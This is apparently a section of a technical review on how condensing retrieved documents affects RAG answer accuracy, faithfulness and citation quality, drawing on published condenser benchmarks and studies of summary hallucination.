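No published experiment appears to compare how often models answer from memory when given full and condensed versions of the same evidence. The link between condensing and answering from memory is an inference from experiments that weakened the evidence in other ways. Sun and colleagues found that models relied more on memory when a passage was less plausible, and Fouilhé and colleagues found that models followed a bare sentence less often than a longer passage making the same claim. Jeripity Venkata attributes the differing results of Longpre and colleagues and Xie and colleagues to the quality of the evidence. Earlier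 work cited in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) also found that the relevance, length and number of passages had an effect, and condensing can change all three.

Condensing might also reduce overrides. Kortukov and colleagues found that a model is more likely to repeat its old answer when that answer appears in the passage. A condenser that removed the mention of Argentina from the match report could make the model more likely to answer "Spain".

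The closest available comparison varies the amount of condensing but does not create conflicts between the documents and the model's memory. In *FlexComp*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained condensers that can replace each 510-token chunk with 34, 10 or 1 summary vectors. With their best condenser and a small Llama reader, the average score for word overlap with the reference answer was 53.8 with 34 vectors, 47.1 with 10 and 39.6 with 1. This drop is smaller than one might expect when a single vector replaces a whole chunk.

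Zhao and colleagues labelled training questions that the reader could answer reasonably well with 34 vectors. For 61% of these questions, one vector was about as good. The vector may have held enough information, or the reader may have already known the answers. In some cases, the reader answered correctly with one vector but not with 34, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this to misleading surface details that the 34 vectors preserved.

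### What can go wrong in a condensed text

The table shows five kinds of noise that condensing can introduce, with invented examples based on a report of the 2026 final.

| Kind of noise | Condensed text | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lost qualifier | "Spain beat Argentina 1–0." | Without "men's World Cup final", this could be any match |
| Missing referent | "They took the title from Argentina." | The condenser dropped the sentence that identifies "they" |
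| Merged entities | "Argentina's Ferran Torres got the goal." | Torres plays for Spain |
| Invented claim | "Spain won on penalties." | The report describes a 1–0 win |
| False report of absence | "The documents do not name the champions." | The report does name them |

These errors affect the answering model in different ways. A lost qualifier or missing referent weakens the evidence, so the model may answer from memory instead. A false statement that the source lacks the information removes the evidence, so the model must answer from memory or decline to answer. Merged entities and invented claims can strongly support a false answer, and a model that follows its context more closely is more likely to repeat them.

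Extractive condensers can easily leave a pronoun without its referent, but they rarely invent claims because they copy whole sentences. A condenser that rewrites the text can make any of the five errors. Errors in summary vectors are harder to see, so in *SARA*, Jin, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn the vectors back into text. In one source sentence, an annotation scheme was for "non-collaborative dialog tasks", but the decoded version had only "different tasks". Another decoded sentence included a claim absent from the original, that rigid templates limit creativity.

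Answers from readers that received heavily condensed text also contained errors. Some named research tasks, such as machine translation, that the documents did not mention. Readers using ICAE, a method that produces summary vectors, often responded that the answer was absent.

A condenser that runs before anyone has asked a question must predict which facts will be needed. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found that the summaries a system writes to free space when its context is full lost about 60% of the stored facts. *Beyond Compressing Everything* (2026) reports that existing condensers scored close to zero under extreme condensing, and attributes this to their limited ability to select evidence for the question. Its own condenser normally uses the question. When the researchers replaced the question with a general instruction to keep useful information, it still beat two condensers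 that ignore the question, at one thirty-second of the original length. Access to the question therefore can't fully explain its advantage over them.

### When a condenser separates facts that belong together

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant but Incomplete*, studied what they call "referential dangling", where condensed text keeps a relevant sentence but drops the information needed to interpret or use it. In one example, the question was which county Tim DuBois was born in. The condenser kept a paragraph about DuBois and one placing Southwest City in McDonald County, but dropped the statement that he was born in Southwest City. The reader answered "I don't know", although the right county was in its context.

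Many condensers score each piece of text separately and keep the pieces with the highest scores. Suppose there is room for two of three equally long sentences, with these invented scores:

- Southwest City is in McDonald County: 0.9
- DuBois became prominent in Nashville: 0.7
- DuBois was born in Southwest City: 0.6

The condenser keeps the first two sentences, although the first and third would have answered the question at the same length. The scoring does not reward it for keeping sentences that depend on each other.

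Hu and colleagues first used Beaver, which keeps the chunks of text most similar to the question, to condense documents to 30% of their original length. Among questions that require a linking fact and whose answer paragraph survived, the linking paragraph was missing for 34% in HotpotQA and about 54% in each of two other multi-step sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. When six condensers were compared on the same 184 HotpotQA questions, this rate ranged from 32% to 60%. The two condensers that use the question had the lowest and highest rates, so using the question did not prevent the loss of linking paragraphs.

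These rates come from an approximate test that counts text as kept if at least half of its content words survive together. In a manual check of 40 flagged cases, the missing paragraph was necessary in 38, but in 26 of those it contained the answer itself. Many of the cases therefore seem to involve losing the answer rather than losing a fact that leads to it.

To test whether better selection would help, the researchers put the missing paragraph back and removed at least as much text from paragraphs that did not support the answer. On the affected questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 57.5% on HotpotQA and from 14.7% to 49.0% on MuSiQue. The text did not get longer, so much of the loss came from what the condenser selected. Removing distracting paragraphs may also have contributed to the gain. The researchers used human labels to identify the necessary paragraphs, and a working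 system wouldn't have those labels.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 77.5% of the same affected MuSiQue questions correctly from the condensed text, and 86.3% when the context contained both necessary paragraphs. It probably supplied many of the missing facts from memory, given that Qwen3-8B answered only 14.7% correctly from the same condensed text. A strong memory can thus hide most of the damage from condensing, but it would help less if the missing fact had changed since the model's training.

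Repairing the condensed text automatically had a smaller effect. A classifier chose up to three omitted sentences to put back, which raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 56.7% to 61.3% and barely lengthened the text. Adding the same number of random sentences raised accuracy to 58.7%, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

### How much of the documents' benefit remains

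Łajewska and colleagues also asked the questions without documents. They tested xRAG, which turns the context into a single summary vector, and LLMLingua, which removes tokens from the context. The table shows the share of Mistral-7B's answers that were exactly correct.

| Question set | No documents | Full text | xRAG | LLMLingua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, all paragraphs | 27.6% | 66.4% | 29.7% | 30.6% |
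| HotpotQA, relevant paragraphs only | 27.6% | 77.2% | 37.4% | 69.6% |
| TriviaQA | 59.0% | 77.3% | 69.1% | 72.7% |

On HotpotQA with all paragraphs, the full text raised the score 38.8 points above what the model achieved from memory, while the condensed versions raised it by only 2 or 3. On TriviaQA, condensing with LLMLingua lowered the score by 4.6 points, a quarter of the 18.3 points that the full documents had added.

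LLMLingua did much better on the relevant paragraphs alone, but it shortened those prompts only from 341 to 312 words on average, compared with 1,515 to 388 words when all the paragraphs were present. Even this light pruning lowered the score by 7.6 points, so the better result isn't evidence that LLMLingua condenses clean text well.

The researchers measured grounding as well as correctness. They had Claude 3 Haiku split each answer into claims and rate how well the original documents supported each one. When Mistral-7B summarised scientific papers, condensing the papers with xRAG lowered its summaries' similarity to the reference summaries only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.80, but lowered the grounding score from 0.97 to 0.39. LLMLingua lowered the grounding score to 0.62. So a summary can resemble the reference in topic and wording while making claims that the paper does not support. The grounding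 score compares claims with the whole source, so it doesn't measure whether a citation leads to the right passage. Mody tested that separately.

The researchers tested which details xRAG's vectors preserved by prompting Mistral-7B to reconstruct the original text from them. For text from the question sets, the reconstructions contained only 28% of the original entities, such as names, dates and numbers. This test may underestimate what the vectors hold, because a model might be able to use a detail in an answer even if it can't reproduce the full text.

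The researchers then retrained xRAG, first on single sentences and then on longer passages with one vector per sentence. Condensing sentence by sentence raised the share of entities that survived from 13% to 50%. On the relevant HotpotQA paragraphs, this version answered 46.2% of a sample of questions correctly, compared with 37.5% for the researchers' copy of the original xRAG, which used one vector for the whole context. Both scores are far below the 77.2% from full text. The experiment covers only one reader and one condenser of each type, so it can't show that condensing always does this much damage.

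### Condensers that lose little

The best condensers in RECOMP (Xu and colleagues, 2023) reduced retrieved documents to 5–10% of their original tokens and lowered question-answering scores by less than 10% in relative terms. *EXIT* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2024) compared RECOMP with newer condensers. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B and the average time per question, including condensing, across Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

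| Text given to the reader | Average correct | Correct on 2WikiMultiHopQA | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full documents | 34.4% | 16.1% | 1.0 |
| RECOMP, extractive | 31.4% | 11.2% | 0.5 |
| RECOMP, abstractive | 34.1% | 22.7% | 1.8 |
| CompAct, abstractive | 34.2% | 16.8% | 8.4 |
| Refiner, abstractive | 34.4% | 16.8% | 13.1 |
| LongLLMLingua, token pruning | 34.8% | 21.5% | 0.9 |
| EXIT, extractive | 37.9% | 24.2% | 0.8 |

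RECOMP's extractive version saved time but lost accuracy, especially on the multi-step questions. It scores each sentence separately and keeps a fixed number, so it is likely to separate facts that belong together. EXIT scores each sentence in the context of its document and keeps as many as seem useful. It led to higher scores than the full documents on all four sets, though it had been trained on HotpotQA. Some of the condensers that write new text took far longer to run than the reader took to answer from the full documents. With a 70-billion-parameter reader, RECOMP's abstractive version cut the total time from 8.4 seconds with the full documents to 4.1 seconds, but lowered the average score from 38.8% to 37.5%.

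*Provence* (Chirkova, Formal and colleagues, 2025) also varies how much it condenses depending on the question. The model reads the question and a passage together, marks each token as useful or not, and keeps a sentence if more than half of its tokens are marked useful. It was trained on labels from Llama-3-8B, which answered questions from numbered sentences and cited the ones it used. Provence can also rerank the passages in the same step, so the pruning adds almost no computation.

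Provence removed 50–80% of the text on seven question sets, from encyclopedia facts to biomedical questions, with little or no loss in the answering model's score, which improved on PopQA. The main test used Llama-2-7B to answer the questions because it relies heavily on context, which makes the test harder. In a separate test with planted sentences, Provence usually kept the right ones but missed them more often when they were at the very beginning or end of a passage.

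SARA instead tries to preserve details that summary vectors lose. It gives the model the most useful passages as ordinary text, which keeps names and numbers intact, and the rest as vectors. It selects passages that add information to those already chosen. With a limit of 512 tokens, Mistral-7B with SARA scored 83.0 for word overlap with the reference answers on HotpotQA, compared with 64.3 with LongLLMLingua and 48.6 with ordinary RAG. However, Jin, Sharma and colleagues had trained SARA's model on HotpotQA questions, which may explain much of its lead.

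Tests that changed one part of SARA at a time are more informative about condensing. Removing the vectors and keeping only the text lowered the TriviaQA score by 5.6 points, so the vectors contributed useful information. In a test with ten passages, the score was 38.5 with one passage as text and nine as vectors, rose to 41.6 with eight as text, and fell slightly with nine as text. In one example, the model named only one dataset when all ten passages were vectors, but answered accurately when five were text.

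### The same condensed text with different readers

The same condenser may help one reader model and harm another. In *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) condensed the documents once for each question, stored the result, and gave every model the same text. Earlier comparisons had typically covered only two to four models and had not shown that every model received identical text.

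One experiment tested 20 reader models on 500 HotpotQA questions, using both the full text and text condensed by RECOMP's extractive condenser. With the full text, the best model scored 31.8 points higher than the worst. With the condensed text, the gap between the same two models was 7.8 points, because the weaker one gained 23.8 points and the stronger one lost 0.2. This is consistent with condensing mainly helping models that have trouble finding evidence in long text, but the experiment did not test the cause.

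The average score rose by 7.4 points, but 19.1% of all answers changed from wrong to right and about 12% changed from right to wrong. The answers that became wrong made up 35.7% of those that were right with the full text. A condenser can therefore improve the overall score while losing evidence that some readers had used successfully.

The effect varied between condensers. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the best and worst readers remained after condensing.

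| Question set and condenser | Readers | Average change in score | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, EXIT | 20 | +1.7 points | 83.6% |
| HotpotQA, RECOMP extractive | 20 | +7.4 points | 24.5% |
| HotpotQA, summaries by a language model | 9 | +13.6 points | 18.1% |
| Natural Questions, Provence | 20 | −2.3 points | 40.3% |
| TriviaQA, summaries by a language model | 13 | −0.4 points | 42.8% |

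Provence tested a much wider range of reader models and found that the average fell by 2.3 points, which is a useful check on the claim of little or no loss. The size of the remaining gap is often uncertain. For RECOMP on HotpotQA, the 95% interval runs from about 0% to 38%.

On MuSiQue, the researchers gave readers the first eight paragraphs as the full text, but the condenser could draw on up to twenty, so some of the gain from condensing must come from the extra evidence. When they gave three readers every paragraph, the gap between the best and worst still shrank to between 8% and 15% of its original size. Unequal access to evidence therefore does not explain the narrowing for those readers.

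Condensing can change which reader seems best. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B had the highest word-overlap score on MuSiQue with the full text, but GPT-4.1-mini scored higher than it with the condensed text. Among pairs of readers whose scores differed significantly with the full text on half of the HotpotQA questions, only 41.7% still differed significantly in the same direction with condensed text. A developer who tests a new reader only on the output of an existing condenser could miss a real improvement. Panthi and Abdelfattah recommend comparing readers on both the full text and identical condensed text.

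## Tests of whether the condenser changes the source

A condenser that is a language model can use its own memory to change what a document says before the reader model sees it. Suppose an article from August 2026 reports that "the world champions drew 1–1 in Lisbon". A condenser trained before the 2026 World Cup final might change this to "Argentina drew 1–1 in Lisbon", which is wrong if another team won that final. A reader model that follows its context perfectly will repeat the error, and researchers who check its answer only against the condensed text will count it as faithful.

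Research on summarisation describes the same problem. *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (2023) tested summarisers on news from after their training period. It uses the term "outdated hallucinations" for statements that used to be true but that the article does not support. *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models* (2024) extended this work to conflicts over names in any subject. Earlier studies covered narrower cases, such as what a model has learned about names and nationalities.

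### Turning text into vectors and back

*When Less is More* tests whether condensers that produce summary vectors change the facts in a text. The condenser reads 256 tokens at a time and turns them into 64 vectors at 4× compression, 16 vectors at 16×, or 4 vectors at 64×. A second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, then tries to write out the original text from the vectors. The researchers trained nine condensers, from 0.6 billion to 90 billion parameters, at each of the three rates, and used the same Llama model with all of them in the main tests.

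BLEU, a common score for reconstructed text, measures how many short runs of words the text shares with the original, and a perfect copy scores 1. But a reconstruction can score well and still get something important wrong, since changing "the white strawberry" to "the red strawberry" alters only one word. The researchers therefore also asked questions that test for two kinds of error.

The first is knowledge overwriting, in which a remembered fact replaces the one in the source. The test passages contain altered facts, such as "Einstein was born in France," and a reconstruction that says he was born in Germany counts as overwriting. The score is the share of questions answered with the source's version instead of a plausible real-world alternative. The 1,954 passages came from two existing collections, one of which Xie and colleagues built for their conflict experiments.

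The second is semantic drift, in which the reconstruction stays on topic but changes how things relate. In one example, "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin" becomes "Except for the dwarves, Thorin is funny." DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote 20 questions for each passage about details such as who did what to whom, what a pronoun refers to, and which words a qualifier applies to. Five of the questions had no answer in the passage, to catch invented details.

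The table gives results at 4× compression.

| Condenser | Overlap with original (BLEU) | Altered facts | Exact relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

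In both families, the largest condenser came closest to the original wording but did worst on both sets of questions. The researchers call this the size–fidelity paradox. However, the smallest condenser isn't always best. At 64× compression, Qwen3-4B scored 0.62 on altered facts, while Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B both scored 0.52.

These error rates are higher than they would be for ordinary text, because the researchers discarded passages that all five Qwen condensers had handled well at 16× compression. This raises every error rate and widens the gaps between condensers, but it hardly affects which condenser makes the most errors.

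It is also unclear whether the wrong facts come from the condenser's memory or from that of the Llama model that writes the reconstruction. Since the Llama model is the same for every condenser, the differences in the table must come from the vectors. But the vectors could either encode "Germany" or be so vague about the birthplace that the Llama model fills it in, and the questions can't distinguish these cases.

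The researchers also tested the reconstructed text as context for MuSiQue's multi-step questions. The score for word overlap with the reference answers was 33.3 with the full text and 9.1 without any text. It was 24.1 with text from the 0.6B condenser, 20.8 with the 4B and 14.6 with the 32B. The smallest condenser preserved 62% of the benefit of the full text, and the largest preserved 23%. On questions about scientific papers, the score fell from 28.9 with the 0.6B condenser to 23.9 with the 32B, compared with 46.2 for the full text. These questions aren't designed to make the text conflict with the model's memory, so the losses could come from any kind of error.

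### Two proposed causes

The researchers link knowledge overwriting to how widely a condenser spreads information across its vectors. A set of vectors can vary in many directions or mostly in a few. Numbers called singular values, written σ, measure the strength of each direction, and dividing each by their sum gives its share *p*. The effective rank is then:

effective rank = *e* to the power of (−Σ *p* ln *p*)

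This is roughly the number of directions actually in use. It is 2 when two directions are equally strong, and about 1.4 when one has 90% of the strength and the other has 10%.

Effective rank rose with condenser size, from 857 for Qwen3-0.6B to 1,067 for the 4B condenser and 1,169 for the 32B. The researchers suggest that larger condensers store a text's general meaning along with many related ideas, so "red strawberry" stays close enough to "white strawberry" to replace it. When they tracked a condenser through training, its effective rank rose and then fell. After the peak, a higher rank went with a lower score on altered facts.

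That is a correlation, and it fits the comparison between sizes poorly. Effective rank rose most between the 0.6B and 1.7B condensers, which scored the same on altered facts. It rose only 3% between the 8B and 32B condensers, but the score fell by 9 points.

The researchers also lowered the rank directly by removing the weakest directions from the 8B condenser's vectors at 16× compression. Light trimming raised its score on one set of altered facts from 89.3% to 91.0%, about a third of the way to the 4B condenser's 94.1%. Heavier trimming reduced the score to 78.0% and then 73.1%. Excess directions may therefore explain part of the problem, but most of them hold information that the reconstruction needs.

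For semantic drift, the proposed cause is that the vectors leave the wording too open. The researchers measured this with conditional entropy, which applies the same entropy formula as CK-PLUG to each word and takes the average:

conditional entropy = average entropy of the next word, given the vectors and the correct text so far

If the reconstructing model assigns a probability of 95% to "white" and 5% to "red", the entropy at that word is 0.29 bits. If it assigns 50% to each, the entropy is 1 bit, and the vectors do not determine the colour.

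Entropy was higher for the larger condensers than for the mid-sized ones, and higher entropy went with lower scores on exact relations. This is also a correlation, and the researchers describe both measures as diagnostic probes, not a complete account of the cause.

They add an argument from information theory. Let *X* be the source, *S* its general meaning and *Z* the vectors. Since the source determines its general meaning:

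*I*(*X*; *Z*) = *I*(*S*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *Z* | *S*)

The left side is the total information the vectors hold about the source. The first term on the right is the information about its general meaning, and the last is the information about the remaining details. If the total is fixed, vectors that hold more of the general meaning must hold less of the detail. The equation doesn't show that larger condensers shift the balance this way.

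*A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (2024) found a related pattern called "lost if surprise". When space was short, summary vectors tended to keep details that matched a text's theme and lose unexpected ones. Those details were unexpected given the surrounding text, not the model's memory, so this is only indirect support.

### How far the result extends

Changing the model that reconstructs the text did not remove the effect. With Qwen3-4B in that role at 16× compression, the 4B condenser scored 81% on one set of altered facts and the 8B condenser scored 75%. The 32B condenser scored only 74% even with an equally large reconstructing model, so a weak reconstructing model does not fully explain its low score.

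The researchers also trained three condensers on scientific text instead of general web pages. On the same altered facts, the 4B condenser scored 82%, the 8B 79% and the 0.6B 77%. The mid-sized condenser again scored highest, but this time the smallest scored lowest.

Another check varied how much the training rewarded reproducing the text versus predicting what came next. Equal weighting worked about as well as any other setting, but the researchers report this check only for the 0.6B and 4B condensers, so a different balance might still help the 32B. They also trained every condenser with the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. Large models often need a lower rate than small ones, so an unsuitable rate could explain some of the drop.

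All these condensers produce vectors and learn to reproduce text word for word, whereas a condenser that writes summaries is supposed to paraphrase. The researchers warn that other types of condenser may respond differently to size. Separate evidence is needed to show whether written summaries change their sources.

### Unsupported claims in written summaries

*EffComp* (2026) used three commercial language models to judge whether condensed HotpotQA documents followed from the originals. On average, 53% of the texts from RECOMP's abstractive condenser did not fully follow, compared with 34% from CompAct, which also rewrites, and 25% from EffComp's own condenser, which is extractive. An extractive condenser is unlikely to invent claims, so many of the cases in that 25% are probably mistakes by the judges or passages whose meaning changed when the surrounding text was removed. The ranking of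 the three condensers is therefore more informative than the percentages.

A summary can also distort its source by making a claim too broad. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes:

- A finding about particular participants becomes a claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
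- A result in the past tense moves to the present. "Did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats becomes "does not significantly increase" them.
- A description becomes a recommendation. Results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" become a statement that the diet "should be considered".

In one case, a trial found that weekly dulaglutide at either of two doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and omitted the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo. A reader who is asked whether the drug is safe in the long term could cite a sentence that seems to answer the question, although the 26-week trial does not answer it.

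The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one such broad conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% did.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude, and Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, worked better. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Most of the newer models in the table did worse than the older ones, but ChatGPT-4.5, which was newer still, produced broad conclusions in only 41% of its summaries after a simple request.

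In summaries of 100 full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists write for other specialists. Other human summaries, such as abstracts, may be less careful. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate the strength of claims in papers. Outside the social sciences and humanities, it tended to rate the claims in abstracts as stronger than those in discussion sections. A RAG system that retrieves only abstracts may therefore start from an overstated version of the findings.

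These results don't show that the broader claims came from memory. The models may just tend to write broadly, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. Another possible cause is that models rate unqualified scientific claims higher than laypeople or experts do, as they did in *Generics in science communication* (2026).

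A test for contradictions alone would miss most of this. *SciZoom* (2026) compared summaries of scientific papers at several lengths and found that they contradicted one another in at most 0.4% of cases. This suggests that outright reversals, such as the one with Thorin, are rare. But such a test wouldn't catch a dropped qualifier, because "the drug is effective" doesn't contradict "the drug was effective over 26 weeks". Two summaries can also agree with each other while both overstate the paper.

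### Newer and reasoning models

Newer models still add unsupported claims. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting such claims, had models summarise more than 7,700 articles on subjects from sport to law, with instructions to use only the passage and not their internal knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro, newly released at the time, produced summaries with unsupported content for 13.6% of the articles. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 all had rates above 10%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Rates were generally higher for longer and more complex articles.

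The scores come from the company's own automatic detector, which passes or fails each summary as a whole. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, also from Vectara, describes limitations in current detectors and introduces a replacement that gives a language model examples of errors that people have marked.

The evidence on whether reasoning makes summaries less faithful is mixed. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, compared three reasoning models with GPT-4.1 on eight collections of texts, prompting GPT-4.1 in nine ways. GPT-5 had the highest average scores for faithfulness. This is compatible with Vectara's results, because GPT-5 could be more faithful than GPT-4.1 and still make errors in one out of ten summaries.

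However, when Yuan and Zhang had GPT-5 reason more, its faithfulness declined on all three collections they tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no steady trend. On scientific papers, one of its faithfulness scores rose from 0.88 without reasoning to 0.98 with a moderate amount, then fell to 0.75 with more. Another score was highest with the most reasoning. Whether reasoning seems to help can therefore depend on which automatic measure is used.

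Human ratings also differed from those of a language model used as a judge. People rated GPT-5's summaries 4.42 out of 5 for faithfulness, and rated those from a method that selects sentences and then rewrites them 3.98. The judge gave both almost perfect scores but put the second method slightly ahead, 4.99 to 4.96.

One of their examples shows how condensing in stages can lose a condition. A guide to cutting vegetables recommends 2–3 inch pieces for cooking and allows longer ones for eating raw. GPT-4.1 summarised the guide in chunks and then combined the results, and the final version gave 2–3 inches for all pieces. A RAG system that summarises each passage before merging the summaries could introduce the same error.

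### Adding memory on purpose

Some condensers mix in memory deliberately. FaviComp, the method of Jung, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Familiarity-Aware Evidence Compression for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, writes a summary with two models at once. The condenser sees the question and the documents. The reader sees only the question and writes helpful background from memory. At each step, the program picks the word with the highest combined score:

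score = α × log *P*(word from the reader's memory) + (1 − α) × log *P*(word from the condenser)

The summary comes from the condenser alone when α = 0 and from the reader's memory alone when α = 1. Jung and colleagues normally used 0.5. They wanted to fill gaps in the documents and make the summary more "familiar", meaning that its wording is more predictable to the reader.

One example question was whether *The Chronicle of Philanthropy* or *Skeptic* was first published earlier. The retrieved documents dated the *Chronicle* to 1988 but didn't mention *Skeptic*. They also described an unrelated magazine called *Philanthropy*. An ordinary summary included that magazine, and the reader named it as the answer. FaviComp's summary added that *Skeptic* first appeared in 1992, and the reader answered correctly. That date came from the reader's own memory, but the reader had not used it when given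 the ordinary summary.

The table shows the share of questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly.

| Text given to the reader | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 19.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Background from memory (α = 1) | 32.3% | 22.7% | 24.8% | 7.6% |
| Full documents | 42.6% | 30.3% | 22.0% | 8.2% |
| Summary of the documents (α = 0) | 39.4% | 30.1% | 25.7% | 7.7% |
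| FaviComp (α = 0.5) | 42.8% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 10.8% |

The mixture did better than either source alone. Its advantage over the full documents was largest on multi-step questions, where retrieval is more likely to miss a necessary fact. With Mixtral-8x7B as the reader, it scored 43.6% on Natural Questions, compared with 46.3% for the full documents. On the multi-step sets, most of FaviComp's advantage over other condensers came from questions whose documents did not contain the answer. When the documents did contain it, FaviComp performed about as well as the others. FaviComp needs about twice the computation of an ordinary summary, and the two models must share a vocabulary.

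These results are reasonable evidence for using the method when documents are incomplete and the missing facts are stable, like a magazine's founding date. But the summary doesn't mark which words came from memory, so neither the reader nor a user can check them separately. A citation for the *Skeptic* date would have no passage to point to.

The method is riskier when a fact has changed. Suppose the condenser has read an unclear report of the 2026 final and gives "Spain" nine times the probability of "Argentina" as the next word, while the reader, from outdated memory, gives "Argentina" 99 times the probability of "Spain". With α = 0.5, the two models count equally, so the reader's stronger preference outweighs the condenser's and the summary names Argentina. The reader then receives its own outdated answer as evidence. None of the five question sets Jung and colleagues used creates such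 conflicts, so their results can't show how often this would happen.

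## Measurements of citation after condensing

If a condenser adds a fact from its own memory, as FaviComp did with the founding date of *Skeptic*, a user can catch the addition by opening the cited passage and seeing that the date isn't there. This works only if the citation leads to the original passage. If it leads to the condensed text, the user finds the date and has no reason to doubt it. Citation scores for condensed documents therefore depend heavily on which text the scorer treats as the source.

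### Scoring a short answer by hand

The usual formulas come from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores cited answers with an entailment model. The model returns 1 if a text fully supports a statement and 0 if it doesn't.

A statement has a recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and its cited passages, joined together, support it. Otherwise its recall is 0.

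citation recall = sum of the statements' recall scores ÷ number of statements

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if the cited passage alone does not support the statement and the statement's other citations still support it without that passage.

citation precision = sum of the citations' precision scores ÷ number of citations

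Suppose a reader model receives three passages: (1) a report of the 2026 men's World Cup final, (2) an article on Spain's 2023 women's title and (3) an article on Argentina's 2022 men's title. It then writes three statements.

| Statement | Passages cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spain beat Argentina 1–0 in the 2026 men's final." | 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| "Spain have won both the men's and the women's World Cup." | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
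| "A record crowd watched the 2026 final." | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Passage 1 supports the first statement on its own, so passage 3 is irrelevant. The second statement needs both of its passages. The report doesn't mention the crowd, so the last citation doesn't support its claim, even if the claim is true. Citation recall is 2/3, or 67%, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. A fourth statement with no citation would lower recall to 2/4 but leave precision at 3/5.

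High scores on both measures don't make an answer useful. A program that copied the first two sentences of the top-ranked passage and cited that passage scored 98.7% on both, but its answers contained only 18.9% of the expected facts.

Gao and colleagues also compared the automatic scores with human judgments, which matched on 85.1% of statements and 77.6% of citations. The entailment model has no label for partial support, so if a passage supports half of a statement and the other citations support all of it, the formula counts that passage as irrelevant. Human graders disagreed with about a third of the "irrelevant" labels.

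### Summaries in ALCE

ALCE uses three question sets. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions with several short answers, QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists, and ELI5 has "how" and "why" questions from Reddit. To test condensing, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT summarise each retrieved passage separately in up to 50 words and drop any it classed as irrelevant. Each summary replaced one numbered passage, so citing the summary also cited the original.

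The table shows how the scores changed, in percent, when summaries replaced full passages. Vicuna-13B is a small open model. Correctness is the share of expected answers or claims that the response contains. For QAMPARI, five correct answers count as a full score.

| Question set and reader | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, ChatGPT | 40.4 → 43.3 | 73.6 → 68.9 | 72.5 → 61.8 |
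| ASQA, Vicuna-13B | 31.9 → 43.2 | 51.1 → 52.7 | 50.1 → 50.0 |
| QAMPARI, ChatGPT | 20.8 → 23.6 | 20.5 → 23.6 | 20.9 → 25.7 |
| QAMPARI, Vicuna-13B | 14.0 → 21.1 | 12.5 → 15.7 | 13.4 → 17.8 |
| ELI5, ChatGPT | 12.0 → 12.5 | 51.1 → 51.5 | 50.0 → 48.2 |
| ELI5, Vicuna-13B | 10.0 → 4.9 | 15.6 → 9.7 | 19.6 → 12.2 |

On ASQA, ChatGPT's answers became more correct but its citations became less reliable, which Gao and colleagues attribute to details lost in the summaries. But on QAMPARI both models improved on every measure, and Vicuna-13B's answers on ASQA became much more correct while its citation scores barely changed. ChatGPT's changes on ELI5 were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

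On ELI5, Vicuna-13B scored lower on every measure when given summaries, but its answers also shrank from about 70 words to 33. The answers of the three other open models tested with summaries shrank by about half as well. A technical problem, such as too little room left in the prompt, may therefore explain part of the drop in scores.

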